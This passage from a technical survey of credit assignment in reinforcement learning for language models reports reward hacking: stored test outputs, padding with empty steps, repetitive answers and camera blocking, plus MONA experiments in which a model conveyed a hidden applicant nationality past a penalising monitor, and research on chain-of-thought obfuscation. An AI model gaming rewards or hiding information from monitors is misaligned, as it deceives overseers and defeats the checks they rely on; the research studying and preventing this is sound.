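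*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that a verifier needs about n/ln n times as many examples when it learns from outcomes instead of step labels, where n is now the number of steps. This ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The thesis also reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps. Such a close match is surprising for an asymptotic formula with no fitted constant, so the measured figure needs independent confirmation.

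Jia and colleagues' theorem is about the number of episodes needed and leaves out computation, since it assumes the learner can find the best-fitting reward function and a good policy for it. It also leaves out exploration by assuming fixed data, whereas in reinforcement learning the current policy determines which answers the model tries next. Jia and colleagues leave that case to future work.

These results suggest that any observed gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than the data. Finer credit could still bring a large benefit, because GRPO, critics and restarts all learn from outcomes checked by the verifier and differ only as algorithms. A second theorem supports one such use of outcomes by showing that rewarding each step with its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding each step with its action value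 instead can lead to a policy whose expected reward is at least a third below the best possible.

### GRPO in classical control

Uniform credit does much worse on the kind of task for which researchers developed the classical methods. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO, which assigns uniform credit, with PPO with a learned critic on five control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), rocking a car up a hill (MountainCarContinuous), and moving two simulated bodies (HalfCheetah and Humanoid). Each configuration had ten runs of one million moves. PPO clearly beat GRPO on every task except CartPole, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated, possibly because the researchers had not tuned its settings.

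De Oliveira and colleagues also replaced the critic with the batch average, a running average of returns, a random number, or no baseline at all. These variants mostly performed about as well as GRPO, so the group average contributed little. One reason is that GRPO's groups combined episodes from different random starting states, so a below-average return could reflect a bad start instead of bad actions. Groups of eight generally did better than larger ones, which the researchers attribute to this mixing of unrelated episodes. In language-model training, by contrast, all answers in a group start from the same prompt.

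The timing of rewards also differs. In these tasks, rewards or penalties arrive throughout the episode, and GRPO weights every action by a number based on the whole return, including rewards earned before the action, which only add noise. With text, a verifier gives one reward, at the end, so training doesn't have this source of noise.

De Oliveira and colleagues point to terminal rewards, clear episode boundaries and strong pretrained policies as reasons why GRPO works for language models. The HalfCheetah results support the second reason, because it is the only one of the five tasks in which episodes never end early, and no critic-free method learned it without discounting. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because every model in Pan and colleagues' comparison was pretrained, and training with a critic still beat GRPO on three of the four tasks.

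Recurring states, which favour bootstrapping, may also matter. In additional runs, de Oliveira and colleagues found that bootstrapping was essential for PPO on HalfCheetah and helpful on Acrobot. But these runs also changed the amount of data per update. PPO with bootstrapping updated after every 128 moves in each of eight parallel environments, or about 977 times in a million moves. GRPO needed complete episodes, which last 1,000 moves in HalfCheetah, so it could collect only 125 batches. Part of the critic's advantage may therefore come from updating earlier and more often, which isn't possible when a verifier scores only finished answers.

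The study is thus better evidence for using critics in agent environments with recurring states than for using them on written derivations.

### Credit rules in published training runs

Developers' choices are also some evidence, though they reflect hardware costs as well as results. Mou and colleagues describe training without a critic as the dominant approach for language models, and most such methods use uniform credit. DeepSeek-R1 (2025), for example, used GRPO, but ByteDance's VAPO (2025) used a critic with a length-dependent λ.

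Limite 1B, a one-billion-parameter model that the company Paradigma released in September 2026, used both approaches. Its first two reinforcement-learning runs subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, and the third used a critic. Prignano and colleagues tested the model on seven sets of mathematics problems after each stage. The last column gives the average change from the previous stage.

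| Stage | Credit rule | Policy updates | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Group average | 213 | +8.4 |
| Second run | Group average | 179 | −0.2 |
| Fine-tuning and checkpoint averaging | None | not applicable | +5.8 |
| Third run | Critic | 59 | +2.7 |

The critic's share of the 2.7-point gain in the third run is unknown, because that run also began from a better model and no run continued from the same starting point with a group average. Prignano and colleagues credit the gain to both changes together. The third run also allowed answers of up to 126,976 tokens, about twice the earlier limit, and average answers became 34% to 46% longer. The table therefore can't show whether uniform credit had stopped producing gains before the critic was added.

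The recipe applies lessons from earlier critic failures. The critic started as a copy of the policy and was updated 501 times before policy training began, then twice for every policy update. Its training data excluded problems that the model always or never solved, so that it would not learn only how hard each problem was. In total, the critic received 619 updates for 59 policy updates, which is considerable extra computation to weigh against any reduction in the number of answers needed.

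For an answer of L tokens, the policy's λ was 0.5^(1/L), which is about 0.99998 at 30,000 tokens. The first token therefore receives about half of the final TD error, whereas in VAPO it receives almost none.

### What published comparisons control for

Most papers that introduce a credit method report that it beats GRPO or PPO. Zhang's survey of 69 papers includes an audit of how 42 of them support such claims.

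| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a matched method that credits whole episodes | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit rule | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| Partly matched model, data and budget | 21 |
| A figure for the credit method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

At most ten of the 42 papers can meet all of these standards, because only ten repeated their training runs. These were one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents and teams of models. Seven other papers repeated only the evaluation, which measures random variation in a trained model's answers but not variation between training runs.

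An ablation doesn't always isolate the effect of the credit rule either. Another change introduced alongside the rule can account for some or much of the rule's apparent gain, as with the mask in SPO-chain and the floor on negative advantages in GRPO-λ.

The survey is a preprint by a single author, who says it is not a systematic review. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so the counts may not hold for the field. Two researchers independently coded the same papers and agreed on 88.5% of their labels, but the labels covered the problems each method addresses, not the items in the table. The audit also measures only what papers report, so a method may work well even if its paper omits the cost. Zhang removed a list of published gains from an earlier version of the survey because the models, data and budgets differed too much for a ranking.

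### A fair comparison

According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed compute budget is better spent on many answers with uniform credit or on fewer answers with finer credit. He conjectures that finer credit becomes the better choice as answers get longer.

A direct test would compare a group average (as in GRPO), a pretrained critic and restarts by training the same model on the same problems with each method. Each would get the same number of generated tokens, including those in continuations that the trainer later discards. GRPO would use its share to generate additional answers. A critic generates no extra text but needs its own training, so researchers should also report total GPU-hours or run a second comparison with GPU-hours held equal.

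A fair comparison would give each method the same amount of tuning. A badly tuned critic can make GRPO look far better than it is, as Yuan and colleagues' repairs to PPO showed, and badly tuned GRPO can do the same for PPO. Two controls would help isolate the effect of credit assignment: uniform credit with the gradient scaled to the same average size, and token weights with the same spread but assigned at random. Taking one gradient step per batch would remove differences in clipping.

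The number of runs determines how small a gain the test can detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across random seeds, three runs per method give a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference between methods, which is too large to confirm a 1-point gain. Sixteen runs per method would reduce it to 0.35. Researchers should also compare scores at token counts chosen in advance, because picking each run's best checkpoint favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

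To test Zhang's conjecture, the experiment would need at least two training lengths, for example 2,000 and 30,000 tokens. The final evaluation should give every model enough tokens to finish, because several published gains came partly from learning to answer within a tight token limit. If the advantage of finer credit over uniform credit is no larger at 30,000 tokens than at 2,000, the conjecture is false for those problems.

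## Credit assignment and reward hacking

If checking signs and exploiting a gap in the tests are equally common habits and raise the pass rate equally, a model needs as many answers to learn one as the other. Finer-grained credit assignment lets it learn either habit from fewer answers, so whether this helps depends on which behavior is rewarded.

### Faulty rewards and faulty credit rules

A reward is faulty if the model receives it for an outcome the developer doesn't want. Suppose a coding task has three tests, and a program that only stores the three expected outputs passes them all. The model starts such a lookup table in 2% of its answers, and its genuine attempts pass 20% of the time. The value of the prompt is then 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216. Exact credit gives the start of the lookup table +0.784 and the start of every genuine attempt −0.016. Uniform credit also gives the lookup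 table +0.784, but the start of a genuine attempt receives +0.784 when the program passes and −0.216 when it fails. Both rules reinforce the lookup table on average, but exact credit does so faster because it removes the noise from the genuine attempts.

A credit rule can be faulty even when the verifier is sound, and better tests do not fix it. The rule may add different amounts to the credit for different answers to the same prompt, so that training optimises something other than the verifier's reward. It may also leave the objective unchanged but give positive credit to harmful tokens, as uniform credit does in individual answers. Improving the credit rule does not stop the model from learning the lookup table if the tests reward it.

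### Paying for empty steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that adding step scores to a sound verifier can ruin training. They used PPO to train a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 5, and a process reward model added as much as 1 for each step. The model began to write many short steps that did nothing, some only a single word or an emoji. In one answer, the opening steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and the empty steps shown at the end scored between 0.12 and 0.20. There were so many steps that the total return reached 146. At an average score of 0.15, 34 empty steps earn 5.1, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

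The labels made this likely. Gao and colleagues marked a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeded. An empty step hardly changes the model's ability to finish, so this rule usually marks it correct when the reasoning before it was sound.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Verifier only | 30.58 |
| Verifier and raw step scores | 11.16 |
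| Verifier and step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Verifier and step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Verifier and step scores with both | 31.44 |

The raw-score figure comes from the first of five epochs, because accuracy fell further afterwards. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so no extra step can receive a positive reward. Delta rewards each step with the difference between two neighbouring scores. With both Clip and Delta, the step scores added only about one point to the verifier's result.

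### Differences that cancel

Raw scores fail as rewards because any extra step with a positive score increases an answer's total reward. Potential-based terms avoid this because they reward only changes in the score, and these changes add up to the same total for every answer to a given prompt, as long as every finished answer has the same potential. If repeating a correct line raises the score by 0.1, the model loses that 0.1 by the end of the answer.

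Delta resembles a potential-based term but subtracts in the opposite direction. If r(k) is the score after step k, Delta pays that step

r(k) − r(k+1)

Gao and colleagues choose the final reward so that the rewards from step k onward add up to r(k). A potential-based term would give a reward of r(k) − r(k−1) at step k, and these rewards would add up to −r(k−1) from step k onward. That sum is fixed before the model writes step k, so it is only a baseline, whereas r(k) depends on the step itself. Delta therefore keeps the scores of later steps out of a step's credit, which removes the incentive to pad, but a step that the scorer overrates still receives extra credit.

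Even a correct potential-based term can fail if credit decays along the answer. Suppose a trainer uses the step scorer as PPO's critic, and a confident but false sentence raises its prediction by 0.3. The prediction falls back 100 tokens later, when the error becomes obvious. At λ = 1, the rise and the fall cancel in the sentence's credit. At λ = 0.95, the fall has a weight of only 0.6%, so the sentence keeps nearly all of its 0.3, and the line that exposed the error is penalized instead. Training then favours text that the scorer overrates, even though the verifier would reject the answer.

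Zhang treats critics, process reward models and model-based judges as proxies for credit unless researchers have calibrated them against continuations or interventions. Of the 42 papers Zhang audited for the survey, 32 propose methods that respond to the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

### Summing the scores or taking the worst

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the exploitation of step scores mainly on adding them up. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished answers, they usually rank each answer by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the same minimum in training. If w is the worst step, the return from step t is

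Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w

In practice, PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/0.1), which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and then sums the results as usual.

Suppose a process reward model gives the steps of the four-step example scores of 0.8, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5. Before any baseline, the two rules assign these credits:

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum-form credit |
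|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | +0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| 2. Finds the substitution | +0.9 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes a sign error | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Repairs it and finishes | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

Summation gives the most credit to restating the problem. The minimum assigns the same low credit to the substitution as to the error, although other answers that use the substitution without the error will raise the substitution's average credit. It also gives the repair no credit and ranks this answer below a correct answer without a mistake, while the verifier gives both a reward of 1. Minimum-form credit therefore changes the objective too. Its advantage is that adding steps can never raise the minimum.

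Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model they had trained on human step labels. With summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. The next table gives the average scores with minimum-form credit and with the verifier alone.

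| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Verifier only | Step scores, with 10% of problems verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The mixed reward's 5-point lead over the verifier on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is fragile, because 4.5 of those points come from solving nine more problems on the 40-problem AMC test. The table also reports each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show what happened later. When training used only step scores, the verifier's reward fell sharply at about training step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every such run.

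By then, the model was writing empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." A process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. Using the minimum step score adds to the problem, because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score.

Another exploit arose from a baseline in which Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score once for every step. If two answers each have scores adding up to 0.5 and the average is 0.1, a two-step answer ends up with 0.3 and a ten-step answer with −0.5. The model learned to put its whole answer into one step. The number of steps depends on the tokens the model chooses, so this subtraction violates the independence condition for baselines. They replaced it with the other answers' return averaged over token positions, using the maximum answer length as the divisor.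 This baseline doesn't depend on the number of steps in the credited answer.

Reward hacking can still occur when a verifier checks the answers. At step 361 of a run with doubled process rewards, the model first produced long, highly repetitive answers that the verifier accepted, and training collapsed by step 365. When the researchers gave such answers a reward of 0, the model learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports a similar pattern with two other kinds of step reward, where reward and repetition rose while accuracy fell. Its own model, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, resisted this. A training recipe in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) instead has the step scorer flag circular reasoning and subtracts 0.3 if the answer is also wrong. Like the repetition detector, this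 penalty can miss cases, because it applies only to circular reasoning that the scorer recognises.

### Stopping credit between steps

Some hacks need several steps. For example, a model might write weak tests and then a program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the weak tests with the later reward, as it should if the reward is right. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, a method that doesn't credit earlier steps with later rewards. It rewards each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be.

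Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both get a quality score of 0.9, and the program then passes 40% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 1.3 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so training does not favor trivial tests. It does this by setting the discount factor between steps to 0. Setting λ to 0 in PPO would not have the same effect, because the value of the next state already includes the expected later reward.

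The Google DeepMind team tested MONA in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code, and a language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced simple tests and high measured rewards, but the programs did badly on thorough held-out tests. Over ten runs of each method, MONA produced better programs despite lower measured rewards.

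In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, but hardly ever triggered the monitor. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced this model's performance, which showed that its summaries still conveyed nationality. With MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were qualitatively the same,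 so something other than the penalty probably kept nationality out of the text.

In these experiments, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. This is good evidence that passing credit back across steps can teach a model to hack a faulty reward.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's optimisation horizon, the agent went from failing, to solving the task as intended, to blocking the camera. With perfect approval, however, a one-step horizon was enough for the intended solution, while noisier approval required a longer one.

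MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, the hack returned when approval was computed by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the episode. VinePPO's restarts also derive credit from finished episodes. This makes credit more accurate for the given reward, but MONA deliberately gives up that accuracy.

MONA also keeps the agent from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they expected developers to detect and patch. MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single step, such as code that stores the expected outputs. Shorter steps leave less room for such hacks but restrict the agent further.

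In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined whether a learned overseer can replace the ideal one. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from the released data, without a full re-run. The last row of the table shows Heath's own best run, in which one classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as approval.

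| Training | Hacking (%) | Intended behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The learned-approval run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledges this and attributes the low success rate to too little training.

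### Bad tokens inside correct answers

Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, note that verifying an answer checks only the final result, so the reasoning may still contain detours and mistakes that the model later repaired. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in answers with positive credit that Qwen3-1.7B-Base wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. They found between 1,942 and 3,119 affected tokens at each checkpoint they analysed. Finding errors in correct answers doesn't prove that training reinforces those errors on average, because the same errors also receive negative credit in wrong answers.

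Their method, TACO, reduces positive credit for tokens that are surprisingly rare in their context. If H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, a token counts as risky when its probability p is below

0.01 × e⁻ᴴ

When the model puts almost all its probability on one token, the threshold is about 1%. When it spreads probability evenly over 20 tokens, the threshold falls to 0.05%, so TACO allows less likely tokens when the distribution is more spread out. With the default settings, a risky token with probability p keeps a fraction 0.1 + 0.9p/threshold of its positive credit and all of its negative credit.

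TACO raised the average score over eight benchmarks on all four models, in three runs each.

| Model | GRPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 44.0 | 46.6 |

The method changed the credit of only about 2% of the tokens in positively credited answers. When Lou and colleagues applied the same reductions to random tokens, the smallest model's average fell to 27.0, so the choice of tokens matters. In longer runs, GRPO's AIME score levelled off and declined, while TACO's kept rising.

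But rarity is only a proxy for error. The published examples are mostly stray or garbled text, such as broken formulas, words in the wrong language and fragments of unrelated text. If a model often makes a particular sign error, TACO gives that error full credit whenever the final answer is correct.

Reducing only the positive credit also biases training against rare tokens. Suppose a very rare token raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. With a baseline of 0.5, its average credit under GRPO is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. If TACO keeps a tenth of the positive credit, the average is 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06, so training discourages a useful choice. At this baseline, the token's average credit is positive only if its success rate exceeds 91%. The same reduction slows the first reinforcement of a rare hack, but only until the hack is common enough to pass the threshold.

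SC-GRPO, a method by Shan and colleagues, shows the model another of its own correct answers and measures how much this changes its prediction at each token. Tokens with larger changes get more of the group advantage. SC-GRPO improved average scores by 8.1% over GRPO across five benchmarks. But if the answer shown is a reward exploit, the extra weight goes to the tokens where seeing the exploit changes the prediction most, and the model may learn the exploit faster. When all answers in a group are wrong, SC-GRPO instead gives a bonus for unusual ones. It compares answers only up to the length of a reference answer, because longer answers would otherwise get a larger bonus.

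### Credit that reaches ungraded reasoning

A reasoning model writes its reasoning and then an output for the user. Developers may choose to grade only the output, so that the reasoning stays informative for people who monitor it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) found that grading the output can still change the reasoning in two ways. The same parameters produce both texts, so a habit learned in the output can carry over to the reasoning. The output also depends on the reasoning before it, so policy gradients credit the reasoning tokens with the output's grade.

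In the second route, credit assignment is correct for the stated reward, since the reasoning did affect the grade. Developers who don't want this effect have to block that credit. They can use R − P for the output tokens and R alone for the reasoning tokens, where R is the task reward and P is a penalty on the output. As in MONA, the update intentionally departs from the gradient of the expected total reward. This does not address the first route, for which Drori and colleagues tried using separate models for the reasoning and the output.

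OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the model's reasoning. This prevents a grader from rewarding or penalising the reasoning directly, but does not by itself block either of the two indirect routes. From their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that developers who train against a monitor should not use later rewards to train earlier steps unless they can tolerate hidden information in the text.

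### Reward and the policy's goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a model doesn't necessarily want reward just because training has reinforced a hack. In a policy-gradient update, the reward multiplies ∇log π. The update strengthens the computations that produced the credited actions, whether or not they concerned reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot might later learn what the button does and still not want to press it.

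On this view, the credit rule helps determine what a model comes to value, because it selects which computations training strengthens. A model that has learned the lookup table may have acquired a narrow habit of storing expected outputs or a general habit of working out what the grader checks. Better credit assignment cannot distinguish these habits on this task, because both produce the same program and get the same credit, but they would lead to different behaviour under a new grader.

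One objection is that training selects for seeking reward even if no single update explicitly teaches the model to do so. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without Specific Countermeasures* (2022) that where the developer's intentions differ from what the graders reward, a capable model that understands its training can score higher by aiming for the reward, so training would favour that aim. Turner's argument implies that the model must first reason this way during training, since an update can't strengthen a computation that never occurred. Language models can easily meet this condition because their pretraining text discusses rewards, graders and cheating.

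Another objection is that some algorithms learn to predict reward and then search for the action with the highest prediction, which makes predicted reward an explicit target. Turner's argument applies most directly to policies trained without such a search. Even where it holds, a policy can exploit a faulty test without valuing reward, so the argument is more relevant to how a hacking model will behave in new situations than to whether it will hack.

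The same distinction limits what MONA can guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues say that it removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, which in Turner's terms means that training stops reinforcing the computations that set them up. They acknowledge that a model could still pursue such hacks for reasons it acquired elsewhere, and cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a policy trained on short horizons may still learn to plan over long ones.

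## Checking credit assignment in a training run

How fast a run reinforces an exploit depends on the credit rule in its code, and the algorithm's name doesn't always identify that rule. In the settings table for AReaL, an open library for training language models, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. In TRL, another library, GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt (Hugging Face, *GRPO Trainer*). Either baseline leaves the expected gradient essentially unchanged, but the amount of noise in its estimate differs. On a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, a batch average of 0.5 gives a mean squared credit of 0.25, while the prompt's own average gives 0.09.

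To find the credit-assignment rule a training run actually uses, a researcher has to read both the function that computes the advantages and the one that averages the loss over tokens.

### The advantage function

In verl, an open library from ByteDance, one file contains both functions. In July 2026 it had 14 built-in ways to compute advantages. The GAE option works backwards through an answer, so each token's credit is its TD error plus a decayed share of the next token's credit:

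Âₜ = δₜ + γλÂₜ₊₁

The run's configuration supplies γ and λ. AlphaApollo is built on verl, and the example PPO command in its *RL Training* guide sets both to 1, so each token's credit is R − V(sₜ). The function accepts only one λ and adds the values back to the advantages to get the critic's target. Decoupled GAE, which helped PPO on long answers, uses separate λs for the advantages and the critic's target, so it needs different code. The last line whitens the advantages by subtracting their average over the batch's tokens and dividing by their standard deviation.

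The GRPO option in verl subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, by default, divides by the group's standard deviation. If a prompt has only one answer, there is no baseline, so the credit is the raw reward. In the same case, one of verl's two versions of RLOO also returns the raw reward, but the other returns zero, so a run using that version with one answer per prompt would learn nothing.

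One run can also use several credit-assignment rules. rLLM, a library for training agents, can use GRPO to train a model that solves problems and plain REINFORCE to train a model that judges the solutions.

### Masks and cut-off answers

An agent's transcript mixes tokens the model wrote with tool output, and a mask marks which are which. The proof that baselines don't bias the policy gradient assumes that the policy sampled every credited token. The policy didn't sample the tool output, so the gradients of that output's log-probabilities don't average to zero. Leaving tool output in the loss also trains the model to predict the tool replies in successful episodes.

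verl's GAE code skips masked tokens, so credit doesn't decay across a long tool reply. However, the last token of the tool call receives the whole change in value that the reply causes, including any luck. The code also ignores a reward stored at a masked position, whereas the GRPO option counts it, because it first adds up the rewards at all positions. A misplaced final reward would therefore disappear under GAE and have no visible effect under GRPO.

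*Algorithm Configurations* for VAGEN, another agent library, lists separate switches for masking the loss and masking GAE. Both switches are off in the PPO example and on in the example of GRPO with masks. PyTorch's documentation requires the loss to use the same masking strategy as the advantage computation.

A training run also needs a rule for answers that reach the length limit. In June 2026, TRL's GRPO trainer had a default limit of 256 tokens and kept cut-off answers in the loss. A sound derivation that is cut off then usually gets a reward of 0, and if other answers succeed, each of its tokens gets negative credit. The DAPO recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* leaves cut-off answers out of the loss. For PPO, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that doesn't end properly, which changes the reward.

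### Averaging over tokens

The loss function scales each token's credit. GRPO as published divides each answer's summed token losses by the answer's length, then averages over answers. Each token in a wrong 2,000-token answer therefore gets half the penalty of a token in a wrong 1,000-token answer.

For example, suppose a group has two correct answers, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 2,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The table gives each token's weight in millionths, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

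| Averaging rule | 1,000-token answers | 2,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | ±217 | ±108 |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | ±144 | ±144 |
| Dr. GRPO with a 4,000-token limit | ±31 | ±31 |

The second rule was the default in both verl and TRL in mid-2026. The first two rows include division by the group's standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits.

The policy-gradient identity shows what the division by length does. It holds for any number computed from a finished answer, so training with the first rule maximises the average of

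(R − b) / L

where L is the answer's length and b is the prompt's success rate, held fixed. From a prefix with value V, an answer that ends at length L is worth (V − b)/L on average. At the bare prompt, V equals b, so length makes no difference. After the sign error in the four-step example, V is 0.3 and b is 0.5. Finishing at 1,000 tokens is then worth −0.0002 and finishing at 2,000 is worth −0.0001, so the model gains by padding an answer that is going badly. After the substitution, V is 0.9 and the shorter answer is worth more.

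*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, identified this bias. According to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the paper claims that the bias makes answers artificially long, especially wrong ones, which agrees with the calculation. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. Switching to it in verl requires changing three settings, which control the averaging, the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from the original model. A run that changes only the averaging setting uses a mix of GRPO and Dr. GRPO.

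The DAPO paper objected to GRPO's original averaging because it penalises long, poor answers too little, and proposed averaging over all tokens instead. Hugging Face notes that this reduces the length bias without removing it. Some bias remains because each answer's own tokens count towards the total. In a batch of 512 answers of 1,000 tokens, doubling the length of one answer lowers every token's weight by only about 0.2%. But if each GPU averages over its own tokens and holds one answer at a time, the rule is the same as in original GRPO.

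Some developers still divide each answer's loss by its length. The recipe for GSPO in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does this, as does the published formula for SAPO, a later method from the Qwen team. LUSPO modifies GSPO by multiplying each answer's loss by its length. These recipes are evidence of what developers use, but they aren't controlled comparisons of the rules.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

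The division by the group's standard deviation gives all answers to a prompt the same factor, so it doesn't move credit within an answer. It changes how much each prompt counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias. With very large groups, a prompt with success rate p gets an extra factor of

1 / √(p(1 − p))

A prompt that the model solves 1% of the time then counts five times as much as one it solves half the time. The effect is much weaker in small groups. With eight answers per group, most groups for the 1% prompt are entirely wrong and contribute nothing, and averaging over all possible groups reduces the ratio from 5 to about 1.4. Very easy prompts get the same extra weight as very hard ones.

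One reason to keep some scaling is that without it, as Hugging Face points out, the size of an update depends directly on the scale of the rewards and the mix of prompts in the batch. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) proposes a compromise called Lite PPO, which subtracts each group's average reward but divides by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch. This scales every prompt in the batch by the same factor, which removes the difficulty bias.

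### Computing a toy batch by hand

The first check is to run the library's functions on a batch small enough to work out on paper. The four answers in the averaging table are enough to identify which group baseline and averaging rule the library uses. The four-step example tests GAE, and at λ = 0.95 its credits should be 0.44, 0.46, 0.07 and 0.7.

The comparison has to use the credits before whitening, because whitening these four by themselves makes the sign error's credit negative, although GAE gave it +0.07. To test the mask, the researcher can insert a few masked positions with absurd values, such as 99, between two steps. The credits of the real steps should not change.

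Running the code is safer than reading its description. In verl's optimal-token-baseline code for multi-turn tasks, a comment lists one option's default as False, but the function sets it to True. TRL's documentation also contradicts itself on the default correction for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. One line lists the default as discarding whole answers when the two differ too much, and another lists it as limiting the correction for each token. The choice affects credit assignment because the model learns nothing from a discarded answer.

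### Testing the baseline

The second check is whether the baseline depends on the current token. The researcher changes the current token and everything after it, including the answer's length and reward, while keeping the prefix and the other answers fixed, and then recomputes the baseline. If the baseline stays the same, it meets the independence condition.

If it changes, the next step is to work out how much harm this does. GRPO's baseline includes the answer's own reward, which only rescales the credit. The OPO option in verl weights each reward by the length of its answer, again including the answer's own. If b′ is the length-weighted average of the other answers' rewards, the credit is

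(1 − L / total length of the group) × (R − b′)

The factor now depends on the answer's own length. With seven other answers of 1,000 tokens each, it is 0.875 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.7 for a 3,000-token one. The option therefore has a mild form of the length bias, even when the run averages over tokens correctly. verl's optimal token baseline has a related problem because its weights include the probability of the current token, but the effect shrinks as groups get larger.

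A researcher can test an unfamiliar credit-assignment rule exactly on a toy model with a two-token vocabulary and answers of at most three tokens. They can list every possible group of answers, compute the rule's expected gradient over those groups and compare it with the true gradient.

### Critic quality by token position

The third check applies only to runs with a critic. The metrics that Hugging Face listed for its PPO trainer in July 2026 include the average value loss but not explained variance, and neither number shows where in an answer the critic fails. A more useful log groups prefixes by position, for example tokens 0 to 500 and 500 to 1,000, and records two quantities for each band. One is the average of R − V, which reveals a critic that overrates or underrates unfinished answers. The other compares the critic with the group baseline:

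1 − (average of (R − V)²) / (average of (R − b)²)

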